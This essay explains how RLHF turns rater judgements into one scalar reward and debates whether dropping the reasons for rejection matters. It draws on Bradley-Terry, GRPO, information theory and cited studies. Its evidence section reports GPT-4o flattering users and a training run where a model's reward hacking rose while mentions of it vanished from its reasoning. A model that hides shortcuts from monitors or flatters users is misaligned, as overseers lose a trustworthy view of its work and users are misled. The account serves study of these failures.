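# Why a single reward cannot say what is wrong with an AI's output, and how to separate the reasons for rejecting it

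## How a judgement of an output becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgements of their output. A person reads an answer and gives it a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or reads two answers and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these judgements and use them to build a rule that gives any new answer a single number, called the scalar reward. They then adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

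A scalar reward measures how good an answer was but doesn't record what was wrong with a bad one, which might be false, offensive, off the point or too long. Each such reason is a ground for rejection. A verdict is the judgement without the reason (acceptable or not, better or worse). Researchers disagree about how much it matters that models train on verdicts alone. Much of the disagreement depends on details of the procedure, so it helps to follow one answer all the way through.

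### From a verdict to a score

Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the model produces two answers. Answer A gives the right year, 1889, in one flat sentence. Answer B is friendlier and better written, but gives the year as 1899. A rater, usually a paid contractor, prefers A because B has the wrong year. The dataset gains one preference pair, consisting of the question, the two answers, and a label marking A as chosen and B as rejected. The rater would have recorded the same label if B had given the right year but insulted the user.

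Some products collect verdicts as a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, while Anthropic's early interface for its Claude models used an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that the most common practice is to discard the gradations and record only which answer was preferred. For Llama 2, Meta kept the gradations and used a training term that required a wider gap in score where raters had reported a wider gap in quality. It dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale. This slightly favours recording only the preference, but it concerns how much worse an answer was, not why it was worse.

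Training calls for far more judgements than people can supply, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would prefer. It is typically a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. The link between that number and the raters' choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

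Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and the sigmoid function σ converts the difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probability.

Suppose the reward model first scores A at 0.5 and B's pleasant prose at 1.5. The difference is −1, so the formula gives a 27% chance that a rater prefers A. The rater did prefer A, and training measures the model's error with a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. Here the loss is 1.31. Training then raises r(A) and lowers r(B). Once A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the predicted chance is 73% and the loss is 0.31. The strength of each push on the scores is one minus the predicted probability, so it shrinks from 0.73 to 0.27 as the prediction improves.

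That calculation uses only the two scores and the label, a single bit that records which answer won. The reward model processes the full text of both answers, and over many pairs it can learn that answers with wrong dates tend to lose. But the losing answer in this pair was also the friendly one, so a reward model that learned to penalize friendliness would fit the label equally well. Only other pairs can distinguish between the two explanations.

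*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six preference pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Any two contractors agreed on a pair about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some of the contractors predicted those contractors' choices 72.4% of the time and the other contractors' choices 69.6% of the time. A reward model therefore predicts a rater's choices about as well as another rater does. In the other quarter or so of cases, two raters may disagree because one was careless, or because one cared about accuracy and the other about tone, and the preference pairs look the same either way.

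### From a score to a changed model

The model in training is the policy, so called because it works as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, the policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and the training software changes the policy's parameters like this:

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

The prompt is x, the output is y, and θ is the set of the policy's parameters, which often number in the billions. πθ(y | x) is the probability that the policy with those parameters writes y in reply to x. This probability is a product of the probabilities of the output's tokens (words or pieces of words), and taking the logarithm is convenient because it turns the product into a sum. The gradient, ∇θ, is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is how fast the log-probability rises as that parameter rises. Together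 the entries point in the direction that makes y more likely. R is the reward, and α is the learning rate, a small positive number that keeps the steps short.

A positive R makes the output more likely and a negative R makes it less likely. The rater's judgement, filtered through the reward model, enters this formula only as the multiplier R. It can lengthen, shorten or reverse the step, but the step's direction otherwise depends only on the output and the policy. For a single answer, rejecting it as false therefore produces the same correction as rejecting it as rude if R is the same. Over many answers the steps add up, and their sum can point in almost any direction.

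For example, suppose a policy has only three possible answers, with one adjustable number for each. It writes B, which has a false date, 50% of the time, C, which has the same false date in other words, 30% of the time, and the correct answer A 20% of the time. If B gets a reward of −1 and the policy is updated once with a learning rate of 1, B falls from 50% to 31.8%. A rises from 20% to 25.6%, but C rises from 30% to 42.5%, because the probability taken from B goes disproportionately to answers that were already likely. The total share of false dates drops only from 80% to 74.3%. Real training works better than this because it will sooner or later sample C and penalise that too, and because a neural network uses the same parameters for many answers, so making one false date less likely often makes similar ones less likely.

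In practice, developers subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the average score, from the reward before multiplying by it. Without a baseline, if every score were positive, training would push up the probability of every sampled answer, and the good ones would just be pushed up more. Subtracting the baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. The result is called the advantage, and it measures how much better an output scored than the others it is compared with.

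Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) computes the advantage in an especially simple way. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) describes it as the "workhorse" for improving reasoning in language models. The policy writes a group of G answers to the same prompt (64 in DeepSeek's experiments), and each answer i with score r_i receives the advantage

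A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The scores can come from a reward model or from an automatic check. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the simplest case, where a program compares the final answer with a reference and gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. If a policy answers the Eiffel Tower question eight times and two of the answers are 1889, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The two correct answers each get an advantage of +1.73, and the six failures each get −0.58, even if one gave 1899, another refused to answer, and a third described Blackpool Tower. If all eight fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

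Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the absolute scale of the scores. In a group of two answers with different scores, the advantages are always +1 and −1, whether one answer was slightly worse or far worse than the other. Larger groups keep only the relative spacing of the scores. Critics also object to the division because, as Lambert explains, it enlarges the updates from questions that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out, but it learns less from hard questions where only one attempt succeeded.

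A single reward also doesn't show where in an answer the mistake is. In its basic form, GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so in answer B the harmless word "opened" gets the same multiplier as "1899". *DeepSeekMath* also tested a version that scores each step of a solution, and it beat the version with one score at the end on both benchmarks. Knowing where a solution went wrong evidently helped, at least in mathematics with a small model. But a low score on step three still doesn't show whether the step contained an arithmetic slip or a misreading of the question.

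Other algorithms differ in ways that matter little here. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains an extra network to estimate the coming reward at each token. This gives different tokens different advantages, but the network learns from the same scalar reward. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on preference pairs, which also contain no reasons. Most RLHF recipes add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Large developers now combine several of these stages with other kinds of training, and the leading ones do not publish full details, so the account above covers the documented core of the method rather than any one company's current recipe.

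### Where the rater's reason drops out

In the Eiffel Tower example, the rater knew that the date was wrong, but the form recorded only a choice, so the reason was lost before any mathematics began. Early systems sometimes used a longer form, and in those cases the reason was lost one step later.

In the best-known case, InstructGPT, a contractor gave each answer an overall rating from 1 to 7 and then answered yes/no questions about it. The questions changed during the project, but they covered whether the answer failed to follow the instruction, invented facts, contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class or gave harmful advice. The contractor then ranked all the answers to the prompt from best to worst. The yes/no flags are nearly a list of reasons for rejection, but the loss that Ouyang and colleagues give for their reward model uses only which answer in each pair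 ranked higher. The paper uses the flags to evaluate the finished models, which invented facts less often than GPT-3 on tasks such as summarisation. Most of the other faults were too rare to show a significant difference between models, and would probably have been hard to train on for the same reason.

Raters also had to weigh one reason against another, and the preference pairs do not record the weights. When collecting training data, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first, but for the final evaluations it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A useful answer with a false detail could win under the first instruction and lose under the second, and the label would not show why. The same paper gives a possible example of a policy learning a preference without the reason for it. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball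 hits a pumpkin at high speed. The researchers suspected, but did not test, that this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters, and the reward model had learned to score hedged answers higher.

OpenAI's WebGPT was a model that answered questions by searching the web. Its raters marked how well the sources supported each claim in an answer, compared two answers on unsupported information, relevance and coherence, and then gave an overall preference. Nakano and colleagues (2021) state in *WebGPT* that they "only used the final comparison rating in training", and that they even merged "much better" with "better". The detailed questions were meant to make the final rating less noisy. A rater who has just checked every claim is less likely to be swayed by good prose. Asking raters for reasons can therefore improve their overall ratings, even if the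 reasons themselves are not used in training.

History partly explains this habit. Reinforcement learning developed on problems such as games and the control of machines, where an engineer can define success as one function. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue that RLHF adopted the same methods even though that condition does not hold, and that a single reward becomes harder to justify when it has to represent many people's desires. They trace where the assumption came from but do not measure how much harm it does. In a more recent lecture, *Lecture 8*, Lambert grants that turning preferences into rewards made the optimisation workable, but blames it for many of the biases in trained models. He describes written critiques and labels on individual words as a richer signal that is harder to collect, and adds that developers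 do not often use them extensively.

Some argue that losing the reason for a rejection matters, because a model corrected without it may learn the wrong lesson. Others argue that training can recover the reason from many verdicts, and some of them also defend the reward hypothesis, the claim that any goal can be expressed as maximising a single number. A third group proposes supplying the reason directly, with a separate reward model for each fault or with feedback in words.

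## The case that a single number hides the reason

People who think the missing reason matters tend to make three complaints at once. A verdict carries less information than the rater had, the same verdicts can fit several incompatible rules, and one score for a long answer does not show which sentence is at fault. These complaints are worth separating because they have different solutions. More verdicts can make up for lost information, for example, but they cannot show which of two rules is right if both rules give the same verdict on every example.

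### How much a verdict leaves out

Suppose a rater reads 100 outputs. Forty are fine, 25 are false but polite, 25 are offensive but true, and 10 are both false and offensive. The rater knows which description fits each output, but the form's only options are "accept" (for the 40 fine ones) and "reject" (for the other 60).

Information theory measures the difference in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The average information in a label is its entropy:

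H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the share of outputs that get a given label, and the sum runs over all the labels. The four descriptions have shares of 0.40, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.10, so the cause carries 0.53 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.33 = 1.86 bits per output. The verdict has shares of 0.40 and 0.60, so it carries 0.53 + 0.44 = 0.97 bits. The form therefore loses 0.89 bits per output, a little under half of what the rater knew. All of the loss comes from rejected outputs, since "accept" fits only one description, so the form loses about 1.5 bits per rejection.

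A finer score recovers some of this information. If the rater takes off one point per fault, 40 outputs score 0, 50 score −1 and 10 score −2, and the score carries 1.36 bits. The missing half bit would separate outputs that are only false from those that are only offensive, since both score −1. A rater could recover all 1.86 bits by taking off 1 point for falsehood and 1.5 for offence, which would give every combination of faults its own score. But the training software only multiplies the update by the score, so the policy would just take a longer step away from insults than from falsehoods. And if the score is supposed to measure how bad an output was, two equally bad outputs have to get the same score, whatever their faults.

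Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* uses a cake to show what a single score leaves out. A judge likes the ganache, wants far more cherries, and writes down "4/5". The baker learns that this cake beat one rated 3, but not that it needs more cherries, and will probably have to bake many more cakes to find out. In a real example from drug discovery, a scoring program gave one molecule 5.037 and another 4.236, although the higher-scoring one bound the target protein more weakly. A breakdown of their properties showed that the lower-scoring molecule contains a basic amine, a chemical group that helps it hold on to the protein, and the other has none. A chemist with that breakdown would try adding an amine to the higher-scoring molecule, but couldn't tell from the two scores alone that the other molecule had anything worth copying.

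The post acknowledges that fuller feedback takes more work from the evaluator, but argues that the evaluator has already done the thinking and only needs to write it down, which adds little when each attempt already takes a lot of time or compute. This is more persuasive for research agents, which by the post's figures run for 5 to 30 minutes per task, than for a contractor comparing thousands of short answers. The post also cites a proof that reinforcement learning can need exponentially more samples than imitation learning. That proof gives little support for collecting reasons, because imitation learning uses demonstrations of good behaviour, not reasons for rejecting bad behaviour.

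A more basic limit of the argument from bits is that the 0.89 bits describe only the label, while a reward model also has the text of the output. If the model can already recognise a false date and an insult, it can find them without a label. But it can't determine from the text which of the two the rater objected to.

### When several rules fit the same verdicts

Suppose that in some set of training data the two faults always come together. Every offensive output is also false, every false output is also offensive, and raters reject all of them and accept the rest. A model that learned to avoid falsehood would match every verdict. So would a model that learned to avoid offence, or to avoid either, or to object only to the combination. These rules disagree about outputs that the data do not contain:

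| Rule the model learned | An offensive truth | A polite falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid falsehood | Accept | Reject |
| Avoid offence | Reject | Accept |
| Avoid either | Reject | Reject |
| Avoid only the combination | Accept | Accept |

The table contains every possible treatment of the two new cases, so the verdicts don't determine how to treat either one. A million more examples of the same kind would not help. The model's behavior will depend on which rule is easiest to learn, and rude words are probably easier to spot than false claims.

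A one-way overlap leaves less ambiguity. If every offensive output is false but some false outputs are polite, rejecting the polite falsehoods rules out "avoid offence" and "avoid only outputs that are both". The rejections still fit both "avoid falsehood" and "avoid either", and a developer would find out which one the model had learned when a true answer was also offensive.

Recording the rater's reason can show which fault led to a rejection, and some researchers have tried attaching reasons to preference pairs for this purpose. But if a rater ticks only "false" for an output that is also offensive, the offence might or might not have been enough to reject it by itself. Raters would have to mark every ground that justifies rejection on its own. The alternative is to collect ordinary verdicts on polite falsehoods and offensive truths. Defenders of the single number expect varied data to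 contain enough such cases already.

In real data, features usually overlap only in part. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, apply a condition from causal inference to reward models. It requires every combination of the features that influence raters to have some chance of appearing in the data. If two features are perfectly correlated, the condition fails and their effects cannot be separated. If they are strongly correlated, the condition technically holds, but learning their separate effects reliably takes a great deal of data.

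To test how much this matters, they used UltraFeedback, a public collection of model answers scored from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They replaced the raters with a formula that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. The reward model was given the texts and the winner of each pair, but not the formula or the separate scores. Correlation between the two scores would make the weights harder to learn. An answer that scores 4 on both features beats one that scores 2 on both, whatever the weights, so that pair gives no information about them. Only pairs in which one answer is more truthful and the other follows the instructions better can provide that information.

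They varied the correlation in the training data and tested each reward model twice, first on unseen examples with the same correlation and then on examples in which the two features tended to conflict.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, opposed features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

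Guessing would score 50%, so at a correlation of 0.9 the reward model had lost about half its advantage over guessing on the opposed examples. It had lost less than two points on familiar examples, so a developer who tested only on held-out data of that kind would have noticed almost nothing. The correlation between the two features in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so this is an ordinary situation. However, the labels came from a formula, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that enough data would in principle fix the problem at any correlation short of perfect.

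Their other experiment suggests that supplying the reason is not always enough. The researchers simulated two groups of raters, one judging answers for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, and labelled each judgement with its objective when training the reward models. In the extreme case, helpfulness raters judged only answers to ordinary requests, and harmlessness raters judged only answers to prompts designed to elicit something harmful. The researchers then tested the models on the missing combinations, such as how a helpfulness rater would judge an answer to a harmful prompt. All three model designs scored just under 55%. Accuracy rose as the researchers mixed the objectives and prompts more thoroughly. The labels were correct throughout, but they helped little when each objective appeared with only one kind of prompt.

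### Which part of the answer was at fault

Suppose an answer has ten sentences, one of which is false, and it scores −1. Under basic GRPO, the update makes the nine good sentences less likely along with the bad one. Identifying the bad sentence would take log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits of information, and the score contains none of that information.

A rater could find the false sentence from verdicts alone by judging half of the answer, then half of the faulty half, and so on, which would take at most four more verdicts. Ordinary training relies on averages instead. A harmless sentence such as "The tower stands in Paris" will appear in both good and bad answers, so the pushes on it tend to cancel. If answers containing it are equally likely to score +1 or −1, the average push on it after 100 answers will typically be within about 0.1 of zero, while the average push on the false sentence will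 be −1. This difference singles out the false sentence, but training needs many samples to reveal it and makes some mistaken corrections along the way.

Undeserved penalties on a harmless sentence don't cancel out across many answers if that sentence usually appears alongside a false one. If the policy tends to mention Gustave Eiffel in answers that get the date wrong, the verdicts fit the rule "don't mention Eiffel" quite well. Training then has an identification problem as well as a noisy signal, because it is hard to tell from the verdicts which sentence caused the rejections.

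Scoring every step narrows down where an error is but, as Stanford AI Lab also notes, doesn't identify its cause. Conversely, a rater who marks a ten-sentence answer "contains a falsehood" identifies the cause but not which sentence is false. A complete correction needs both, which is one reason feedback in words appeals to critics of scalar rewards.

### Pushing a chatbot from one fault to another

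The blogger Scott Alexander made an early version of this argument in December 2022, during ChatGPT's first weeks. He argued that careless RLHF would keep replacing one fault in a chatbot with another. He did not know OpenAI's instructions to its raters, but guessed that answers were supposed to be helpful and clear, true, and inoffensive. Penalising unhelpful answers would then encourage the bot to make things up, penalising made-up answers would encourage it to offend, and so on.

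In one example, ChatGPT gave an inoffensive falsehood instead of saying that men are taller than women on average, which most people would not mind hearing from a chatbot. Alexander attributed this to the bot's uncertainty about a question that sounded enough like an offensive one. In another, it lacked the answer to a question and made up one that sounded helpful.

The mechanism is real, since in the Eiffel Tower policy described earlier, probability taken from one wrong answer went mostly to another wrong answer that was already likely. But whether training keeps cycling between bad answers depends on whether a good one is available. For the height question, "Men are taller on average" is true, helpful and inoffensive, so a rater with all three goals in mind would score it highest, and training that samples it often enough should settle on it. When the model doesn't know the answer, the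 goals conflict, because admitting ignorance is honest but not very helpful. Somebody then has to decide which goal matters more, even if the reason for each rejection is recorded.

The height example looks more like a problem of identification. ChatGPT had presumably lost points for demeaning generalisations about men and women, and those low scores would fit the rule "avoid comparing the sexes" about as well as "avoid demeaning people". Giving a reason with each score might have helped. Some raters may also have marked down frank answers to questions like this one, in which case the reward itself was wrong. We can't tell from a single exchange which it was.

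Alexander also mentioned that the method needed many examples. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had needed about 6,000 bad outputs to halve the failure rate of a story-writing model it was training to avoid violence. Alexander allowed that RLHF might still work, since some people manage to be helpful, truthful and polite, and expected OpenAI to solve its immediate publicity problem. But Alexander worried about later systems in which even one failure would be disastrous.

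### Evidence from trained models

If one signal stands for several qualities, training on it could improve some of them and damage others. There is decent evidence that this happens. It is harder to show that the missing reason caused the damage, because a reward can also be wrong, meaning it favours behaviour the developers don't want. One way to tell these explanations apart is to ask whether the failure would probably have happened even if every verdict had come with an accurate reason. If so, the reward was wrong.

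The most systematic evidence comes from *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025). The researchers trained four small open models, with between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on about 100,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. They started with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the chosen answers, then trained one copy of each model with PPO and another with DPO. They tested five qualities before, during and after training.

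| Quality | What the test measured | Average change after RLHF | Stage mostly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Share of 983 wrong actions that the model failed to call wrong | Fell from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | Fine-tuning, then PPO or DPO |
| Toxicity | Worst of five continuations of a provocative sentence | No clear change | Slight rise in fine-tuning, then a fall |
| Stereotyping | Share of 1,152 stereotyped statements the model agreed with | Rose by 150% | Fine-tuning |
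| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions | Fell by 25% | Fine-tuning |
| Privacy | How often the model revealed details it had been told to protect | Leaks rose by 12% | PPO or DPO |

The same training data made the models better at one thing, worse at three others, and about the same at a fifth. Critics of a single signal would predict this pattern. But the last column shows that most of the stereotyping and most of the lost truthfulness came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains models to copy answers and uses no reward or rejected answers. Compressing a judgement into a number therefore can't have caused most of either problem.

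A missing reason may still have played a part, because the label "chosen" doesn't record why a rater preferred an answer. In one training example that Li and colleagues picked out as harmful, a user asks whether blonde people are really dumb, and the chosen answer begins by saying that some stereotypes are well-founded. The rejected answer was vague, so a rater might well have preferred the chosen one for at least engaging with the question. Fine-tuning copies the whole chosen answer, including the part about stereotypes, because nothing in the data marks that part as a defect. The toxicity result has a similar explanation. A toxicity detector flagged 5.7% of the chosen answers and 8.6% of the rejected ones, so imitating the chosen answers taught the models some toxicity, and comparing them with the rejected answers then taught the models to reduce it.

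Privacy is the clearest failure in the PPO and DPO stages. Li and colleagues suggest that the pairs about helpfulness made the models more willing to do whatever the user had just asked, even if the user had earlier asked them to keep a phone number secret. Adding reasons to the pairs probably wouldn't have prevented this. If every pair had come with the note "more helpful", the models would have learned the same lesson. The data needed examples where helping was wrong, so an incomplete reward explains the leaks better than a missing reason does.

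Another problem is that the ethics and stereotyping tests both ask yes-or-no questions. "Yes" is always right on the ethics test, since all 983 actions are wrong, and always wrong on the stereotyping test. A model that had merely become more inclined to say yes would therefore look both more ethical and more prejudiced. Li and colleagues explain the stereotyping by suggesting that RLHF made the models more agreeable. The two largest changes in the results may both come from this tendency, but the ethics test had no harmless actions to check whether the improvement was real. The models are also small and old by current standards. The researchers expected larger ones to behave similarly but did not test any.

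In the best-known case, an OpenAI update in April 2025 made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering such things as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and gives each signal a weight. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. A signal can lose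 its influence in this way without changing at all. Suppose a flattering answer scores −1 on the primary signal and +2 on the thumbs. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 it gets −0.4 overall, and with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 it gets +0.2. (These numbers are made up. The published account gives no weights, and it describes no experiment that removed the thumbs signal alone.)

The problem was mostly a wrong reward. Users who gave flattery a thumbs-up did like it, so the signal recorded their opinion accurately, and training increased what they approved of. OpenAI's first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), similarly said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper who has since left OpenAI, went further in a comment quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

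Recording reasons might still have helped the developers. OpenAI writes that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", but the rating doesn't identify what. If users had recorded "this was correct" separately from "this made me feel good", OpenAI could have trained on the first and ignored the second. But users would have had to notice that an answer had flattered them and admit that this was why they liked it. OpenAI's own testing had a similar gap, with no test for sycophancy before release. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

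The third case comes from a training run at Google in which the training signal acted on the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any product. Google analysed it to estimate the effect of such training, and looked for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a model a good score without properly doing the task. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but solutions with signs of a hack became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

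If the 26% rise fairly reflects the number of hacks, silent hacks became about four times as common. Anyone who watched only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was going away. In a comparable run after Google removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the silent hacking.

A reward applied in the wrong place explains this better than a missing reason does. If a score falls when the reasoning mentions a shortcut, a model can keep its score up by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them, and the second was evidently easier to learn. Attaching an accurate reason to each low score ("you discussed a shortcut") would have described the problem without correcting it. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes a rule from the same report against training directly against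 the monitors that read a model's reasoning or using their output as a training signal. That rule changes what the reward applies to without adding reasons to it.

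## The case that one number is enough

Most of these failures came from rewarding the wrong behaviour, so a defender of scalar rewards can answer that a better reward would fix them. Defenders also argue that a good scalar reward leaves out less than critics think. The most general version of this argument starts from what a goal is.

### Any goal as a single number

In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single reward. For a chatbot, this implies that some way of scoring answers would give the highest score to the policy its developer wants. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-authored, went further and proposed that maximising reward could account for intelligence. Its example is an agent that earns a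 point for every round pebble it collects. To collect many, the agent might have to learn how tides move pebbles, how to use vehicles and how to persuade people to help. By the same logic, a chatbot would learn about falsehood and offence without being taught about each separately if avoiding both earned the most reward.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a goal for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories (everything an agent observes and does), including gambles between histories. They prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

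- **Completeness:** for any two options, you prefer one or are indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C.
- **Independence:** if you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
- **Continuity:** if you like apples best and chocolate least, some gamble between the two is exactly as good as a banana.
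- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same experience before two possible futures multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that experience.

The first four conditions come from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern and guarantee one number for each whole history. The fifth makes it possible to split that number into rewards for single steps, so it matters little for a chatbot that gets one score per answer.

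Because the theorem holds in both directions, a critic has to find a reasonable goal that breaks an axiom. Skalse and Abate prove in *The Reward Hypothesis is False* that no scalar reward that depends only on the current step, as rewards usually do, can express certain tasks involving several objectives or risk aversion.

For example, suppose a developer wants answers to be as helpful as possible while the average safety score stays at zero or above. A bold answer scores 1 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, and a cautious answer scores 0 and +1. The best permitted policy gives each kind of answer half the time. But a policy that maximises a single reward always gives whichever answer has the higher reward, and if the rewards are equal, every mixture does equally well. So no reward for individual answers makes the half-and-half policy the only best one. Bowling and colleagues use an example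 with the same payoffs to show that this kind of goal violates independence and continuity.

Such goals are real, but they concern limits on averages. Most of what raters object to in an answer looks more like "falsehood is twice as bad as offence", which breaks no axiom. Completeness is a more practical worry, because *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters often have no preference until the form asks for one. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Bowling and colleagues answer that people can have rational goals even if they behave irrationally. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but RLHF can learn only from behaviour. However, a rater with no real preference probably can't give a reliable reason either.

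Silver and colleagues wrote that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that a weighted sum can never select certain compromises. Suppose one answer scores 10 for accuracy and 0 for tact, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. With weights that add up to 1, the balanced answer always gets 4, and one of the others always gets at least 5. Many people would still choose the balanced one. This is a good objection to weighted sums, but a single number doesn't have to be a weighted sum. A rater who compares whole answers can put the balanced one first, and a reward model can learn to give it the top score.

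Their other points have more to do with missing reasons. An agent that has learned from separate rewards can adapt quickly when priorities change, and its developers can check whether a bad decision came from an unwanted trade-off. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent might develop its own internal signals, much as evolution selected for reproduction and produced animals that feel hunger and thirst, but they think it is more practical to design separate rewards than to wait for an agent to discover them. They also agree that a scalar reward is enough for acquiring knowledge and imitation, although separate rewards might make learning more efficient.

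A number can rank outcomes, and it can also be the signal that teaches a learner why they rank that way. The reward hypothesis is about ranking. If it is true, some reward function would put every possible answer in the right order. But the policy gets that function's values only for answers it has written, and it could fit all of those values and still learn the wrong rule for other answers. If the hypothesis is false for some unusual goals, that would not necessarily make reasons more useful for ordinary goals. Whether scores can teach the reasons depends on how many scores there are and which answers they cover.

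### Recovering the reasons from many verdicts

Suppose a rater takes off 2 points for falsehood and 1 for offence, and records only the total.

| Output | Score |
|---|---|
| True and polite | 0 |
| False but polite | −2 |
| True but offensive | −1 |
| False and offensive | −3 |

Falsehood lowers the score by 2 and offence lowers it by 1, whether or not the other fault is present. A learner can therefore work out both penalties from the scores, even though the rater gave no reasons. The first three scores are enough if the penalties add up, and the fourth, for the output with both faults, confirms that they do. If that output had scored −5, the two faults together would lower the score by more than the sum of their separate penalties.

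Preference pairs can reveal the same penalties. If these scores determine choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, raters will choose a polite truth over an offensive truth 73% of the time and a polite truth over a polite falsehood 88% of the time. The logarithms of the odds are then the original penalties, 1 for offence and 2 for falsehood. This works because raters are inconsistent. If they always chose the better output, the pairs would show that falsehood is worse than offence but not how much worse.

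This works only if the faults sometimes occur separately, because if they always occur together, any two penalties that add up to 3 fit the scores. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of ρ between two features multiplies the data needed for a given precision by 1 / (1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.63, the figure for truthfulness and instruction-following in UltraFeedback, multiplies it by about 1.7, while 0.9 multiplies it by 5.3 and 0.99 by 50. The extra data needed for ordinary correlations is therefore manageable, provided that the learner can already recognise each fault.

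If a reward model can't detect one of the faults that lower the reward, more data may not help. Suppose offence lowers the reward by 1 and falsehood by 2, and the model can detect only offence. If 80% of offensive outputs and 20% of polite ones are false, offensive outputs score −2.6 on average and polite ones −0.4, so the model estimates the penalty for offence as 2.2 instead of 1. It will then score true but offensive outputs too low and false but polite ones too high. More data of the same kind will make the estimated penalty more precise but won't correct it.

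*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) shows how much can depend on the way qualities are represented. The researchers asked people which qualities they valued in AI responses, then tested whether those priorities predicted how much weight each quality had in their ratings. The coefficient linking priorities to weights was 0.00 when the researchers represented each quality with a proxy taken from the text, and 0.85 when they used other participants' impressions of how strong each model was on that quality. An analyst who used only the text proxies would have wrongly concluded that people's priorities didn't show up in their ratings.

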